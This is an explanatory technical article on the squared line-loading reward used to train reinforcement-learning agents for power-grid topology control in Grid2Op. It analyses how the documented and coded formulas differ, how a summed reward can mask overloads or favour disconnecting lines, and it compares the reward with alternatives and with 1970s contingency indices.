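# Squared line-loading margins as a reward for power-grid control, and how well they track blackout risk

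## How a grid becomes overloaded and how a learning agent is asked to prevent it

A transmission grid is the network of high-voltage lines and substations that carries electricity from power stations to local networks. Its operators spend much of their time keeping lines from carrying too much current. An overloaded line can drop out of service, other lines then have to carry its current, and in bad cases the failures spread until customers lose power. Since 2019, researchers have trained software agents to prevent overloads on simulated grids using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. One common reward grows as the current on each line falls further below the line's limit. Operators want to avoid blackouts, and it is not obvious how closely a higher reward corresponds to fewer of them.

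### Why lines have limits

Current heats the metal it passes through. A line loses I²R of power as heat, where I is the current and R is the line's resistance, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. The introductory white paper *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) explains that the hot conductor expands and sags, and if it hangs low enough, current can jump from it to the ground and endanger anyone nearby. Cables and transformers do not sag, but too much current can wreck them, and they are very expensive.

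The thermal limit is the highest current a line may carry before heat makes it sag or damages it. The true limit changes with the weather, because wind, sunshine and air temperature affect how hot the line gets. Line loading, written x here and usually rho in the literature, is the current on a line divided by its thermal limit. A line is overloaded when x is above 1. Heat is proportional to the square of the current, so a line at x = 0.5 produces a quarter of the heat it would at its limit, and a line at x = 1.1 produces 21 per cent more than at its limit. The metal takes time to warm up, and Kelly and colleagues point out that an overload rarely disconnects a line at once. Operators usually have a little time to find a remedy before protective equipment disconnects the line.

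Besides watching heat, grid operators must keep voltage close to its intended value (Kelly and colleagues give a band of 90 to 110 per cent) and make sure power stations produce as much as customers consume at every moment. Line loading doesn't directly measure voltage or the balance between production and consumption.

### How one lost line becomes several

Power spreads over every path between the power stations and the customers, with more of it taking the paths of lower resistance, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* compares this to water spreading through a network of canals. The output of the stations, the demand of the customers and the connections between them together determine the flow on every line.

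If three identical parallel lines supply a city that draws 1,800 amperes, each carries 600. With a limit of 800 amperes per line, that is a loading of 0.75. If lightning disconnects one line, the city still draws 1,800 amperes, so the other two carry 900 each and are overloaded, at 1.125. If nobody acts in time and a second line disconnects, the last one has to carry all 1,800, more than twice its limit, and the city soon loses power. A chain of outages like this, in which each lost element shifts flow or voltage stress onto others, is called a cascade. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) attributes real blackouts to cascades of overloaded lines. This is a simplification, since Kelly and colleagues also count voltage collapse among the causes of major disturbances.

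Operators usually guard against this by giving the grid N-1 security, which means it stays within its limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line or generator. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) is worded a little more leniently, as it applies this test after both a listed failure and the operator's remedial actions. The three lines above were not N-1 secure even before the lightning, though none was loaded to more than three-quarters of its limit. Had the city drawn 1,600 amperes, each line would have carried 0.67 of its limit, and the loss of one would have brought the other two exactly to their limits. On a real, meshed grid, the safe loading differs from line to line because it depends on where the flow goes when something fails.

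### What an operator can change

Kelly and colleagues list the remedies for an overload from least to most expensive: switching a line in or out, splitting or joining the connection points inside a substation, changing what the generators produce, and cutting off customers. The first two are topology actions, since they change how the network is connected without changing what the generators produce.

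Splitting a substation can relieve an overloaded line. The lines, generators and customers that meet at a substation connect to metal bars called busbars, which normally act as a single electrical point. For example, a substation might receive 500 amperes from one power station and 400 from another, and send all of it to a city over a short line and a long line, each with a limit of 600. The short line has less resistance, so it carries more of the current, say 650 amperes against 250, which puts it at 1.08 times its limit while the long line is below half of its own. The operator then moves the 400-ampere station and the long line onto a separate busbar. The short line now carries only the 500 amperes that arrive on its own busbar, a loading of 0.83, and the long line carries the other 400, a loading of 0.67. The city receives as much current as before and neither station has changed its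 output, but each station now depends on a single line.

Redispatch would instead relieve the same overload by changing the planned output of generators. The two stations would produce about 8 per cent less, and a plant on the city's side of the lines would make up the difference. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), who designed the *RL2Grid* training tasks with grid operators, say redispatch costs money, for instance through more expensive fuel and compensation for renewable producers. They treat topology actions as almost free, but note that experts disagree about how often the switches can operate before the equipment wears.

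Splitting a substation costs little, but operators don't do it all the time, mostly because there are too many ways to do it. A substation with n connections can share them between two busbars in 2ⁿ⁻¹ different ways, including unworkable ones. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, count 178 usable splits on a grid of 14 substations and 66,810 on one of 36. Each split is a single move, and a good plan may need several in the right order while demand and weather change. Conventional optimisation methods cope badly with this and operators fall back on experience, which is why there is interest in programs that learn.

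### How an agent learns

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives the state, which describes the flow on each line, what each generator produces and each customer consumes, which lines are in service, and how the substations are arranged. The agent then chooses an action, which may be to do nothing. The simulator computes the new flows and returns the next state and the reward, a single number for that step. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and it is now usually a neural network. Training changes the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

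Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from step t onwards is

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

where r is the reward at each step. The choice of γ matters more than it may seem to. If a step lasts five minutes, a day has 288 of them. With γ = 0.99, a reward one day ahead has about 5 per cent of the weight of a reward now; with γ = 0.999 it has 75 per cent. An agent trained with the lower figure gets almost no signal from a blackout that its present choices will cause tomorrow.

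### The competitions and their test grid

Much of this research grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) describes the first round, which opened in May 2019 and lasted six weeks. A hundred people signed up and about 15 of them submitted often. Agents could use only topology actions. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports that competitions followed every year until 2023. The grids grew from 14 substations to 36 and then 118. From 2020 agents could also redispatch generators, and in some rounds they faced a simulated opponent that disconnected lines during an episode.

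All but the first round used Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE. It normally advances in five-minute steps, so a week takes 2,016 steps and a 28-day episode takes 8,064. The agent sets the grid's connections and, where the rules allow, the generators' output, and a power-flow solver calculates the resulting power flows. If a line stays overloaded for too long, the simulator disconnects it. An episode ends early at "game over", the simulator's version of a blackout, which occurs, for example, when some customers lose their supply. In most competitions, the simulator handled voltage and the balance of production and demand for the agent.

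Much of the published work uses the smallest of these grids, a lightly modified version of a standard engineering test case. Grid2Op's *Available environments* lists it with 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads (points where the grid delivers power to customers). The original test case has no thermal limits, so Marot and colleagues had to invent them for the 2019 competition, which they wanted to be realistic, possible to win and hard enough to be interesting. Two corridors of lines connect the two halves of the grid. The designers tightened the limits mainly along the western corridor, until overloads occurred there about 3 per cent of the time when the agent did nothing. They set the limits of the other lines above the highest flow they had seen in the standard layout. Line loadings on this grid, and the ease with which some lines keep a comfortable margin, are therefore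 partly a result of how the competition was designed.

### Rewarding margins in place of blackouts

The designers' true objective is low blackout risk at acceptable cost. They train the agent to maximise a proxy reward, a quantity they can compute at every step and hope will lead to the behaviour they want.

An agent rewarded only for getting through an episode would have to wait until the end for feedback. Kelly and colleagues compare this delay to chess and Go, where the usual reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move in between, so the learner has to work out which moves deserved the credit. On a 28-day episode, an agent makes thousands of decisions, most of them harmless, before it learns whether it has succeeded. Van der Sar and colleagues warn that with rewards only at the end, it may take many episodes before the agent's estimates reflect what its early actions led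 to. The problem would be worse on a real grid, where large blackouts are rare and a learner could wait years for one. A dense reward avoids the wait by giving the agent information at every step. If a substation split lowers the loading of the fullest line from 0.98 to 0.80, a reward based on margins can register the improvement within five minutes.

Line loadings are a sensible basis for such a reward because they show when an overload is approaching. They also seem to contain most of the information an agent needs on the small grid. When Zetto and colleagues gave an agent only the loadings, it learned faster and more steadily than agents given more measurements, and its best results were about as good.

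The margin reward was first used to score agents in the 2019 competition, where Marot and colleagues treated the sum of squared-margin terms as a proxy for the grid's spare capacity. Raising this sum was supposed to reduce energy losses, slow the ageing of equipment and leave room for manoeuvre. They dealt with blackouts separately, by giving zero for any scenario that ended in game over. In later rounds participants could choose their own training reward, and several kept this one. Van der Sar and colleagues find it, sometimes rescaled, in at least five published agents, and it is among the rewards that come with Grid2Op.

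The evidence does not all favour dense rewards, either. Zetto and colleagues compared six rewards on the 14-substation grid, where an agent that does nothing lasts 847 steps on average, or about three days of a 28-day episode. Their best agent learned from a plain survival reward, 1 for each step it got through and 0 at game over, and at its peak lasted 98.4 per cent of the episode. The same kind of agent reached 92.8 per cent with a more elaborate reward based on overloads and disconnected lines. But these agents plan by tree search, simulating sequences of actions before choosing one. The search can reveal a failure several steps away, so it probably provides much of the guidance that would otherwise have to come from a dense reward. An agent that responds only to the present state does not have this help. The six rewards did not include the squared-margin reward, so the experiment does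 not show how well it would have done.

So the two questions are whether agents that collect more margin reward have fewer blackouts in the simulator, and whether the simulator's blackouts track blackout risk on a real grid.

Blackout risk means the probability of blackouts weighted by their size. A common measure is the expected energy not delivered, which is the sum, over all possible blackouts, of each one's probability times the energy customers would go without. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 50,000 megawatt-hours then counts the same as an even chance of losing 100. Game over doesn't measure size, because it ends the episode whether one small town or the whole grid has lost power. An agent can avoid it for a month without showing anything about rare, very large failures. RTE's developers don't claim otherwise, and Grid2Op's documentation describes it as a research testbed that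 has not been tested in production. An agent that never had to manage voltage, on a grid whose limits were set by contest organisers, could be good at avoiding game over while its effect on blackout risk remained unknown.

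## The reward for a single line and its two formulas

A line's margin is the unused share of its thermal limit, which is 1 − x, or zero if the line is overloaded. Grid2Op's description says that each line earns the square of its margin, as the name "squared-margin reward" suggests, but its code uses a different formula. Under both formulas, a line earns 1 when it carries no current and 0 at its limit, so the discrepancy is easy to miss, but between those points they give an agent nearly opposite priorities.

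### The description and the code

The reward's name in the software is L2RPNReward, after the initials of the competition. In the source code of Grid2Op, a short description stands above the calculation. It defines the margin as above and gives the reward as "sum (margin of this powerline) ^ 2". For a single line this is the documented form:

documented score = (1 − x)² if x is at most 1, otherwise 0

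The calculation below it takes the absolute value of the current on every line, in amperes, since the direction of flow doesn't matter. It then adds 0.1 ampere to each thermal limit "for numerical stability", presumably to avoid dividing by zero if a limit is zero. With a limit of 800 amperes, this changes the loading by about one part in 8,000. The code then divides the currents by these limits to get the loadings, replaces any loading above 1 with 1, and stores the result as x.

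The line after that departs from the description. It computes `1.0 - x**2`, where the two asterisks mean "to the power of", so it squares the loading and subtracts the result from 1. This is the coded form:

coded score = 1 − x² if x is at most 1, otherwise 0

The same line of code also replaces negative scores with zero, which has no effect because x can no longer exceed 1. The program then adds up the scores of all the power lines. It returns zero instead if the power-flow solver has failed or the episode is over, even if the agent reached the end successfully. It deducts nothing for an illegal action, whereas the 2019 competition gave zero for that step.

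The reward's history shows that its designers meant the coded formula. *Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2021), an internship report written in 2018, describes the simulator behind the first competition. Lerousseau first considered counting the overloaded lines. But a count is the same for any two states with equally many overloads, however full the other lines are, and it can jump when a loading near 1 changes slightly. Lerousseau therefore used the negative sum of the squared loadings, so that overloaded lines would count heavily and safe ones lightly. The coded formula is the same, with 1 added for each line and a cap at the limit.

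Lerousseau also helped design the 2019 competition, for which Marot and colleagues published the scoring function as f(x) = 1 − (1 − x)². Their x is the margin, while the x in the code is the loading. Since the loading is 1 minus the margin, their function equals 1 − loading², the same as the code. They explained that extra margin should count for more on a heavily loaded line, which soon becomes a bottleneck, than on a lightly loaded one, where it adds little to what the grid can carry.

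An older version of Grid2Op uses the same `1 - x ** 2` but has no formula in its description. So the calculation came first, and somebody later added a formula that doesn't match it, perhaps by taking the phrase "squared margin" literally.

The coded form also has a physical meaning. A line's heat grows with the square of its current, so x² is the heat it produces as a share of its heat at the limit, and 1 − x² is the share still unused. The documented form has no such interpretation. But a higher coded reward doesn't necessarily mean lower energy losses across the grid, because the reward weights every line equally, whatever its resistance and limit.

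### Relieving a busy line or an idle one

The slope of each formula shows how much an agent gains by lowering a line's loading slightly. It is −2(1 − x) for the documented form and −2x for the coded form. Both slopes are negative below the limit, so the score falls as loading rises.

| Line loading x | Documented score | Documented slope | Coded score | Coded slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
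| 0.1 | 0.81 | −1.8 | 0.99 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | 0.75 | −1 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | −0.1 | 0.0975 | −1.9 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent can lower one loading by 0.05, either from 0.95 to 0.90 on a nearly full line or from 0.10 to 0.05 on a nearly idle one. With the coded form, the agent earns 0.0925 for relieving the full line and 0.0075 for relieving the idle one. The documented form swaps these rewards, so the agent earns about twelve times as much for relieving the idle line.

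This matters most when agents have to choose an action. Many programs run the agent only when a line's loading reaches an activation threshold, and otherwise do nothing. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof, 2023) gives the usual range for this threshold as 0.8 to 1 and uses 0.95. At a loading of 0.95, the coded slope is 19 times as steep as the documented one.

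With the documented form, nearly all of the immediate reward for an action would therefore come from its effect on the other lines. The agent might still learn to relieve the full line, because it would lose all later rewards in a blackout. But that feedback is late and infrequent, and a reward at every step was supposed to improve on it.

### Sharing current between two lines

Most topology actions lower the loading of some lines and raise that of others, so the choice of formula affects which actions an agent prefers. Suppose two lines have an average loading of 0.5. If both are at 0.5, their total reward is 0.50 under the documented form and 1.50 under the coded form. If one is at 0.95 and the other at 0.05, the totals are 0.905 and 1.095. An agent that maximised the documented form would therefore choose the state with a line close to overload, while one that maximised the coded form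 would choose the even split.

The cause is the curvature. The second derivative is +2 for the documented form and −2 for the coded form. If two lines have an average loading of a and each differs from it by d, with neither above its limit, their total scores are:

documented total = 2(1 − a)² + 2d²

coded total = 2(1 − a²) − 2d²

Unevenness adds 2d² to the first and subtracts 2d² from the second. In the example, d is 0.45, so 2d² is 0.405, which is the whole difference between the even and uneven states.

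If a line's margin is m, its documented score is m² and its coded score is 2m − m². When two states of a grid have the same total margin, the 2m terms add up to the same amount in both and only the squares differ, so the two formulas rank the states in opposite order, however many lines there are. The formulas agree when an action lowers some loadings and raises none, since that can never reduce either score.

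The total margin seldom stays the same on a real grid, but the two formulas can still give opposite results for an ordinary remedy. In the earlier example of a substation split, the short line's loading fell from 1.08 to 0.83 and the long line's rose from 0.42 to 0.67. The documented total falls from 0.34 to 0.14 because the long line's score drops by more than the short line's rises, while the coded total rises from 0.83 to 0.86. An agent that chose actions by their documented score at the next step would therefore leave the short line overloaded.

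Grid2Op also offers a linear alternative called LinesCapacityReward. As long as the total loading doesn't exceed the number of connected lines, the reward equals 1 minus the average loading of those lines. It gives 0.5 to both states in the two-line example because a unit of loading lowers it by the same amount on a full line as on an empty one.

### Overloaded lines

In the substation example, the split removes an overload, but the coded total rises by only 0.03 because the cap gives a line at 1.08 the same zero as a line exactly at its limit. Without the cap, the total would have risen from 0.65 to 0.86.

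Lines at 110 and 190 per cent of their limits also both earn zero, although the second produces three times as much heat. Under the simulator rules that Manczak and colleagues describe, a line above 150 per cent disconnects immediately, while the agent has two time steps, or ten minutes, to fix a smaller overload. An agent that brings a line down from 140 to 105 per cent has made real progress, but that line's score stays at zero. The slope of the coded formula is steepest just below the limit, at almost −2, and is zero just above it.

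Marot and colleagues wanted every score to be zero or more, so that zero could be the penalty for breaking the rules. Without a cap, the coded form would give a line at 110 per cent −0.21 and one at 190 per cent −2.61. With enough overloads, a legal action would then have scored less than an illegal one, which scored zero. The documented form needs the cap because the square of a negative margin is positive. Without it, a line at 190 per cent would earn 0.81, the same as a line at 10 per cent.

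The cap partly restores the fault that Lerousseau found in counting overloads, because it treats slight and severe overloads alike. Some developers have worked around this. Van der Sar and colleagues list an agent from 2020 whose reward combines the coded form with a deduction of 50 times the amount by which each line's loading exceeds 1. A line at 110 per cent loses 5 points, and one at 190 per cent loses 45. The coded form can never give more than 20 points on a grid of 20 lines, so the 45-point deduction outweighs everything else.

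### Disconnected lines

A disconnected line carries no current, so its loading is zero and it earns the maximum score of 1 under both formulas. In both the description and the code, a healthy but idle line gets the same score as one knocked out by lightning.

Whether an agent gains by disconnecting a line depends on where the current goes. In the earlier example of three identical lines that supply a city, losing one raised the loading of the other two from 0.75 to 1.125. The total under the documented formula rises from 0.19 to 1.00, because the lost line now gets a perfect score and the other two already had low scores. The total under the coded formula falls from 1.31 to 1.00.

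Suppose three identical parallel lines each have loading x, and one goes out while the other two stay within their limits. For any such x, the documented total rises by 1.5x² and the coded total falls by the same amount.

If a second of the three lines went out, the last one would be at 2.25 times its limit and score 0, while the two disconnected lines would score 1 each. The total would be 2.00 under either formula, more than when all three lines were in service. The simulator wouldn't give that reward, because under the 150 per cent rule the last line would disconnect at once and the city would lose power. Only the game-over rule, not the formula for a single line, gives this outcome a low score.

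The coded form can also favour disconnection when the lines are unequal. Suppose a city draws 600 amperes through two parallel lines that carry 300 each. One line has a limit of 400 amperes and the other 1,200, so their loadings are 0.75 and 0.25, for a coded total of 1.375. If the agent switches out the smaller line, the larger one carries all 600 amperes at a loading of 0.5, and the total rises by more than a quarter, to 1.75. No line is near its limit, but the supply is less secure because the city now depends on a single line. Before the switch, losing the larger line would have overloaded the smaller one and left operators a few minutes to respond. After the switch, losing the larger line would black out the city immediately.

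An agent can't disconnect every line, because cutting off customers ends the episode. But it still has an incentive to disconnect an individual line wherever the other lines can take over its current. LinesCapacityReward partly removes this incentive by leaving disconnected lines out of the average. In the example of the unequal lines, this reward stays at 0.5 when the agent disconnects the smaller line, so the agent neither gains nor loses.

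### The formulas in published papers

Marot and colleagues, Manczak and colleagues, and van der Sar and colleagues all give the coded form. Manczak and colleagues divide it by the number of lines, which keeps it between 0 and 1, as some learning algorithms require, and doesn't change which of two grid states scores higher. They expect the reward to encourage an even distribution of load, and van der Sar and colleagues similarly write of balanced flows. Both descriptions fit the coded form but would be wrong for the documented one.

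*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) gives the documented form under the name L2RPNReward. The experiments ran in Grid2Op, and the agents trained on the coded form if the researchers imported L2RPNReward from that package, or on the documented form if they wrote their own version from the equation. Importing seems more likely, since they describe it as the conventional reward from the competition, but only their training code could settle the question.

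Which formula they used would affect how to interpret their results. Their agents trained on line loading alone survived for less time than agents also rewarded for staying close to the standard grid layout and for switching rarely. If the first group used the documented form, the formula could be the cause, because it gives a higher reward when loading is uneven. If they used the coded form, the cause has to be something else, such as the treatment of disconnected lines or a lack of training.

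Descriptions in words are often too vague to identify the formula. De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025), in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, write only that their reward "calculates the squared margin", and cite both Grid2Op and the paper by Manczak and colleagues, which give different formulas. Van der Sar and colleagues list this agent under the coded form. They worked from released code, where it existed, for rewards that developers had not documented. Zetto and colleagues describe part of another agent's reward as favouring "global safety margins based on the available line capacity", which fits the documented, coded and linear forms.

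Reported scores are just as ambiguous. Manczak and colleagues measure how efficiently an agent runs the grid by its average reward per step survived. If every line had the same loading, an average of 0.75 per line would mean a loading of 0.5 under the coded formula but about 0.13 under the documented one, so a reader who used the documented formula would greatly underestimate the load on the grid.

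Readers also can't assume that an agent trained on "the default reward" had this one. Lautenbacher and colleagues say that many papers use it as a default, but Grid2Op's *Reward* documentation describes it as "historical", and the standard 14-substation environment comes with a different reward, meant for grids where agents can redispatch generators. A researcher has to specify L2RPNReward by name, and then gets the coded form. Anyone who programs the reward from its description gets the documented form, without any warning from the software, because both formulas run without error and produce scores in the same range.

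## Adding up the lines and hiding an overload

The reward for a time step is the sum of all the lines' scores, so it can be high even when one line scores zero. If every line in a 20-line grid is at 0.6 of its limit, each scores 0.64 under the coded form and the total is 12.8. If one line is at 1.2 and the other nineteen are at 0.4, the overloaded line scores zero but the others score 0.84 each, so the total is higher, at 15.96. The documented form also gives the overloaded grid a higher reward, 6.84 compared with 3.2 for the safe grid.

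Even without the cap on loadings, the overloaded grid would score higher than the safe one. The overloaded line would score −0.44, but its grid would still total 15.52, compared with 12.8 for the safe grid. The uncapped total is 20 minus the sum of the squared loadings, which is 7.2 for the safe grid and 4.48 for the overloaded one. The overloaded line would have to reach 2.04 times its limit before the two totals were equal. With the cap, no loading on that line alone would make them equal. If the remaining lines stay at 0.4, the total drops below 12.8 only when at least five lines are overloaded.

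Larger grids make this worse because each line is a smaller part of the total. On a grid with 20 lines, if one goes over its limit, the loading on the other nineteen only has to fall from 0.6 to 0.57 to make up for it. The standard 118-substation test grid has 186 lines by Lerousseau's count, and the loading on the other 185 only has to fall from 0.6 to 0.597.

An agent can only choose among the states its actions can reach, so this arithmetic doesn't prove that it would ever cause an overload to raise its reward. That depends on where the power flows when a line opens or a substation splits.

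### The same sum in an index from 1979

Power engineers ran into this problem about forty years before the competitions. To check N-1 security, operators have to work out what would happen after each possible outage, or "contingency", and the computers of the 1970s were too slow to fully analyze them all. *Automatic Contingency Selection* (Ejebe and Wollenberg, 1979) proposed a quick way to rank outages by expected severity, so that engineers could run the full calculation from the top of the list and stop once the cases became harmless.

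The ranking used a performance index. Davis (2009), in *Multiple-Element Contingency Screening*, gives the version for line flows as

PI = Σ (W / 2n) (f / f_max)²ⁿ

where f is the power on a line, f_max is its limit, W is a weight for that line, and n determines how steeply the penalty grows. The limits here are in power instead of current, which makes little difference while voltages are near normal. The usual choice was n = 1. If W is also 2 for every line, the index is simply the sum of the squared loadings, and the coded reward without its cap is the number of lines minus the index. A high index is bad and a high reward is good, but otherwise they rank states identically.

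Davis recounts that when other engineers applied the index to the American Electric Power system in early trials, it missed important outages and listed unimportant ones. The original tests had used grids with at most 29 buses (connection points). Part of the trouble was that the method estimated the change in the index from its slope instead of calculating the flows after each outage. Such an estimate is unreliable for a change as large as the loss of a line. Mikolinnas and Wollenberg fixed most of this problem in *An advanced contingency selection algorithm* (1981). Their rankings were essentially the same as those from an approximate flow calculation for every outage, and took a fraction of the computing time. Grid2Op calculates the flows after every action, so its reward never had this estimation error.

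The other problem was the sum itself, which could hide an overload, an effect engineers called "masking" by 1981. *Contingency Severity Analysis Using Linearized Flow Bound Estimates* (Cheng, 1984) describes an outage that heavily overloads one line but lowers the loading of some others. The index can then fall, which puts the outage near the bottom of the list. The 20-line grid is an example. Masking can also happen when several lines near their limits add up to as much as a real overload. For example, two lines at 0.9 have squared loadings that sum to 1.62, while a line at 1.2 and another at 0.4 give 1.60.

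Masking is probably more harmful in a reward than in a ranking. Engineers used the index to decide which outages to examine, then ran the full calculation to get the loading of each line. A false alarm wasted some computing time, and they missed an overload only if its outage ranked below the point where they stopped checking. A learning agent has no second calculation to correct the reward. If the sum is higher with an overload, the agent learns that the overload was bad only if it leads to losses later in the episode.

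The engineers of 1979 also had a better reason to use a sum of squares than today's reward designers do. According to Davis, they chose it partly because its slope was easy to compute. Balu, Bertram and colleagues, in *On-Line Power System Security Analysis* (1992), found that methods that first calculate the flow on every line are generally more accurate, in part because engineers can then combine the flows into a severity measure as complex as they like. Those methods needed more computing, but a grid simulator has already calculated the flows by the time it calculates the reward, so a designer can use a better formula than the sum of squares with little extra computing.

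### Attempts to reduce masking

A higher exponent makes an overload count for more. With fourth powers in place of squares, the 20 safe lines sum to 2.592 and the overloaded grid to 2.560, so the overloaded grid still looks slightly better. With sixth powers the sums are 0.93 and 3.06, and the overloaded grid looks worse. If the designer kept the cap, sixth powers would still give the right order, but the rewards would be close, at 19.07 and 18.92, because a capped line can lose at most one point.

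The exponent that works for one grid may fail on another. With the same loadings on 186 lines, the exponent has to be 8. If the 20 safe lines are at 0.95 instead of 0.6, it has to be 14, and then a single line at 1.9 adds about 8,000 to a sum that is otherwise below 10. A neural network would probably learn poorly from rewards on such different scales. Cheng also objected that nobody had an efficient way to estimate changes in the index for exponents above 2, but this doesn't matter when a simulator supplies the flows.

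Engineers also tried unequal weights. Davis gives the example of weighting a 500-kilovolt line more heavily than a 69-kilovolt one. In the 20-line example, a weight of 4 on the overloaded line is enough to make the overloaded grid score as riskier than the safe one (8.80 against 8.28). But the designer has to know in advance which line will overload. If the weight is on the wrong line, the overloaded grid scores 4.96 and looks safer again.

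Halpin, Fischl and Fink (1984) chose the weights systematically, to catch as many dangerous outages as possible with the fewest false alarms. Cheng thought this promising but warned that the best weights are very sensitive to the grid's structure and limits. An agent that splits substations changes that structure with every action, so it could soon make the chosen weights obsolete.

A simpler index, which Cheng credits to Albuyeh and others, adds up only the overloaded lines. The safe grid then scores 0 and the overloaded one 1.44. But a grid with every line at 0.99 also scores 0, the same as an idle grid. Engineers who used this index had to ignore heavily loaded lines or rank those cases separately. As a reward, it would give an agent no warning before the first overload, and early warning was the main reason to reward margins.

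The 2020 agent's reward combines the two approaches by taking the coded form and subtracting 50 times each line's excess loading. For the grid with one line at 1.2, the deduction is 10 points and the total falls to 5.96, well below the safe grid's 12.8. Small overloads are still masked, because the nineteen lightly loaded lines add up to 3.16 points more than the safe grid's total, and the deduction exceeds that only when the overload is above 6.3 per cent. With the bad line at 1.05, the total is 13.46 and the overloaded grid again scores higher than the safe one. To rule this out for every possible combination of loadings on 20 lines, the designer would have to deduct a further 19 points for each overload, however small.

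To address masking, Schäfer and Verstege (1990), in *Adaptive procedure for masking effect compensation in contingency selection algorithms*, rewrote the index as a vector norm, a measure of the overall size of a list of numbers. A common family of norms raises each number to a power, adds the results and takes the corresponding root. As the power grows, the norm approaches the largest number on the list. A reward based only on the most heavily loaded line is therefore the limiting case of this approach, and it avoids the enormous numbers that high powers can produce.

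### Rewarding only the fullest line

Several competition entries used a reward of this kind. Van der Sar and colleagues trace it to an agent from 2020 and find it in three later ones, from 2022 to 2024. If x_max is the highest loading on the grid, the reward is

2 − x_max if x_max is below 0.95

2 − 2x_max if x_max is 0.95 or more

The reward drops from 1.05 to 0.10 when the fullest line reaches 0.95, becomes zero at the limit and is negative above it. Van der Sar and colleagues also find that 0.95 is the median activation threshold among published agents. An agent with that threshold would get a large bonus for bringing the fullest line back below the level at which the program consults it. The developers usually combined the formula with game-over penalties of −10 to −300. Two other entries used no trained reward and chose the action that gave the lowest x_max in a one-step simulation.

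Another agent from 2022 had a reward that treats safe and overloaded grids differently:

reward = exp(−u − 0.5k)

Here k is the number of disconnected lines. If no line is overloaded, u is the amount by which x_max exceeds 0.5, or zero if it doesn't. If any line is overloaded, u is the sum of the overloaded lines' loadings. The table shows the three rewards for several states of the 20-line grid, with every line connected.

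| State of the grid | Coded form | Maximum loading | Exponential reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty lines at 0.6 | 12.80 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Twenty lines at 0.94 | 2.33 | 1.06 | 0.64 |
| One line at 0.94, nineteen at 0.4 | 16.08 | 1.06 | 0.64 |
| One line at 1.2, nineteen at 0.4 | 15.96 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Five lines at 1.2, fifteen at 0.4 | 12.60 | −0.40 | 0.002 |

The maximum-loading reward scores every safe state higher than every overloaded one, whatever the size of the grid. But it gives the same score to a grid with only one line at 0.94 as to a grid with all twenty lines at 0.94, even though almost any outage in the second grid would cause further overloads. It also gives no credit to an agent that relieves four of five equally overloaded lines, whereas the exponential reward does because it adds up the overloads.

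A line that the agent can't relieve causes a different kind of masking. Suppose a single line at 0.9 feeds a town. Its loading depends only on the town's demand, so no topology action can lower it without cutting the town off. As long as that line is the most heavily loaded, the agent can raise another line's loading from 0.5 to 0.85 without changing the maximum-loading reward. The coded form would fall by 0.47.

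Disconnecting a line can also raise the maximum-loading reward. In the earlier example of two unequal lines supplying a city, switching out the smaller line lowers the highest loading from 0.75 to 0.5. The maximum-loading reward rises from 1.25 to 1.50, even though the city now depends on one line. The exponential reward falls from 0.78 to 0.61 because it counts the disconnection.

### When opening a line raises the sum

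Electricity flows already minimise one weighted sum of squares, so it may seem odd that opening a line can lower another. The proof uses a simplified calculation called the DC approximation. Lerousseau lists its assumptions: lines lose no power, all voltages are close to normal, and the voltage angles at the two ends of a line are nearly equal. The voltage angle θ at a substation is how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind a common reference. The power on a line from substation i to substation j is then

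f = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / X

where X is the line's reactance, the opposition to alternating current that comes from its magnetic field. On high-voltage lines, reactance largely determines how power divides between routes.

Let S be the sum of Xf² over all lines. Imagine any other pattern of flows, g, that would carry the same production to the same customers, whether or not physics allows it, and let d be the difference g − f on each line. Then

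S(g) = S(f) + 2 Σ Xfd + Σ Xd²

The middle sum is zero. Since Xf equals θᵢ − θⱼ, we can regroup the sum by substation, multiplying each angle by the net amount of d that leaves there. That net amount is zero because f and g both balance at every substation. The last sum can't be negative, so the real flows have the lowest S of any pattern that serves the same customers. Physicists call the equivalent result for resistor networks Thomson's principle.

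If production and demand stay fixed and everyone keeps their supply, the flows after a line opens are a pattern with zero on that line. This pattern was already among the candidates before the line opened, so it can't have a lower S than the original flows. Splitting a substation can't lower S either, because flows that balance on each busbar separately also balance on the two together.

The reward weights each line's f² by 1/L² instead of X, where L is the line's limit. Without the cap, it equals the number of lines minus the sum of f²/L². The two sums would always rise and fall together if X were proportional to 1/L² on every line, but it need not be. A line twice as long has about twice the reactance and the same thermal limit. On the 14-substation competition grid, the organisers set the limits by hand.

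For two parallel lines that supply a city, the condition is easy to work out. If the agent opens line 1 and line 2 stays within its limit, the reward rises when

(L₂ / L₁)² > 1 + 2X₁ / X₂

With equal reactances, line 2's limit must be more than 1.73 times line 1's. The two lines above, with limits of 400 and 1,200 amperes, easily meet this condition.

Opening a line can even increase the current a grid can carry. The two unequal lines carry equal currents, so together they can supply only 800 amperes before the smaller one is overloaded, while the larger one alone can supply 1,200. Lerousseau writes that switching lines off only lowers a grid's capacity, which would be true if operators could control how the current divides between lines. A reward that rises when a line opens may therefore reflect a real gain in capacity, but it doesn't account for the lost backup.

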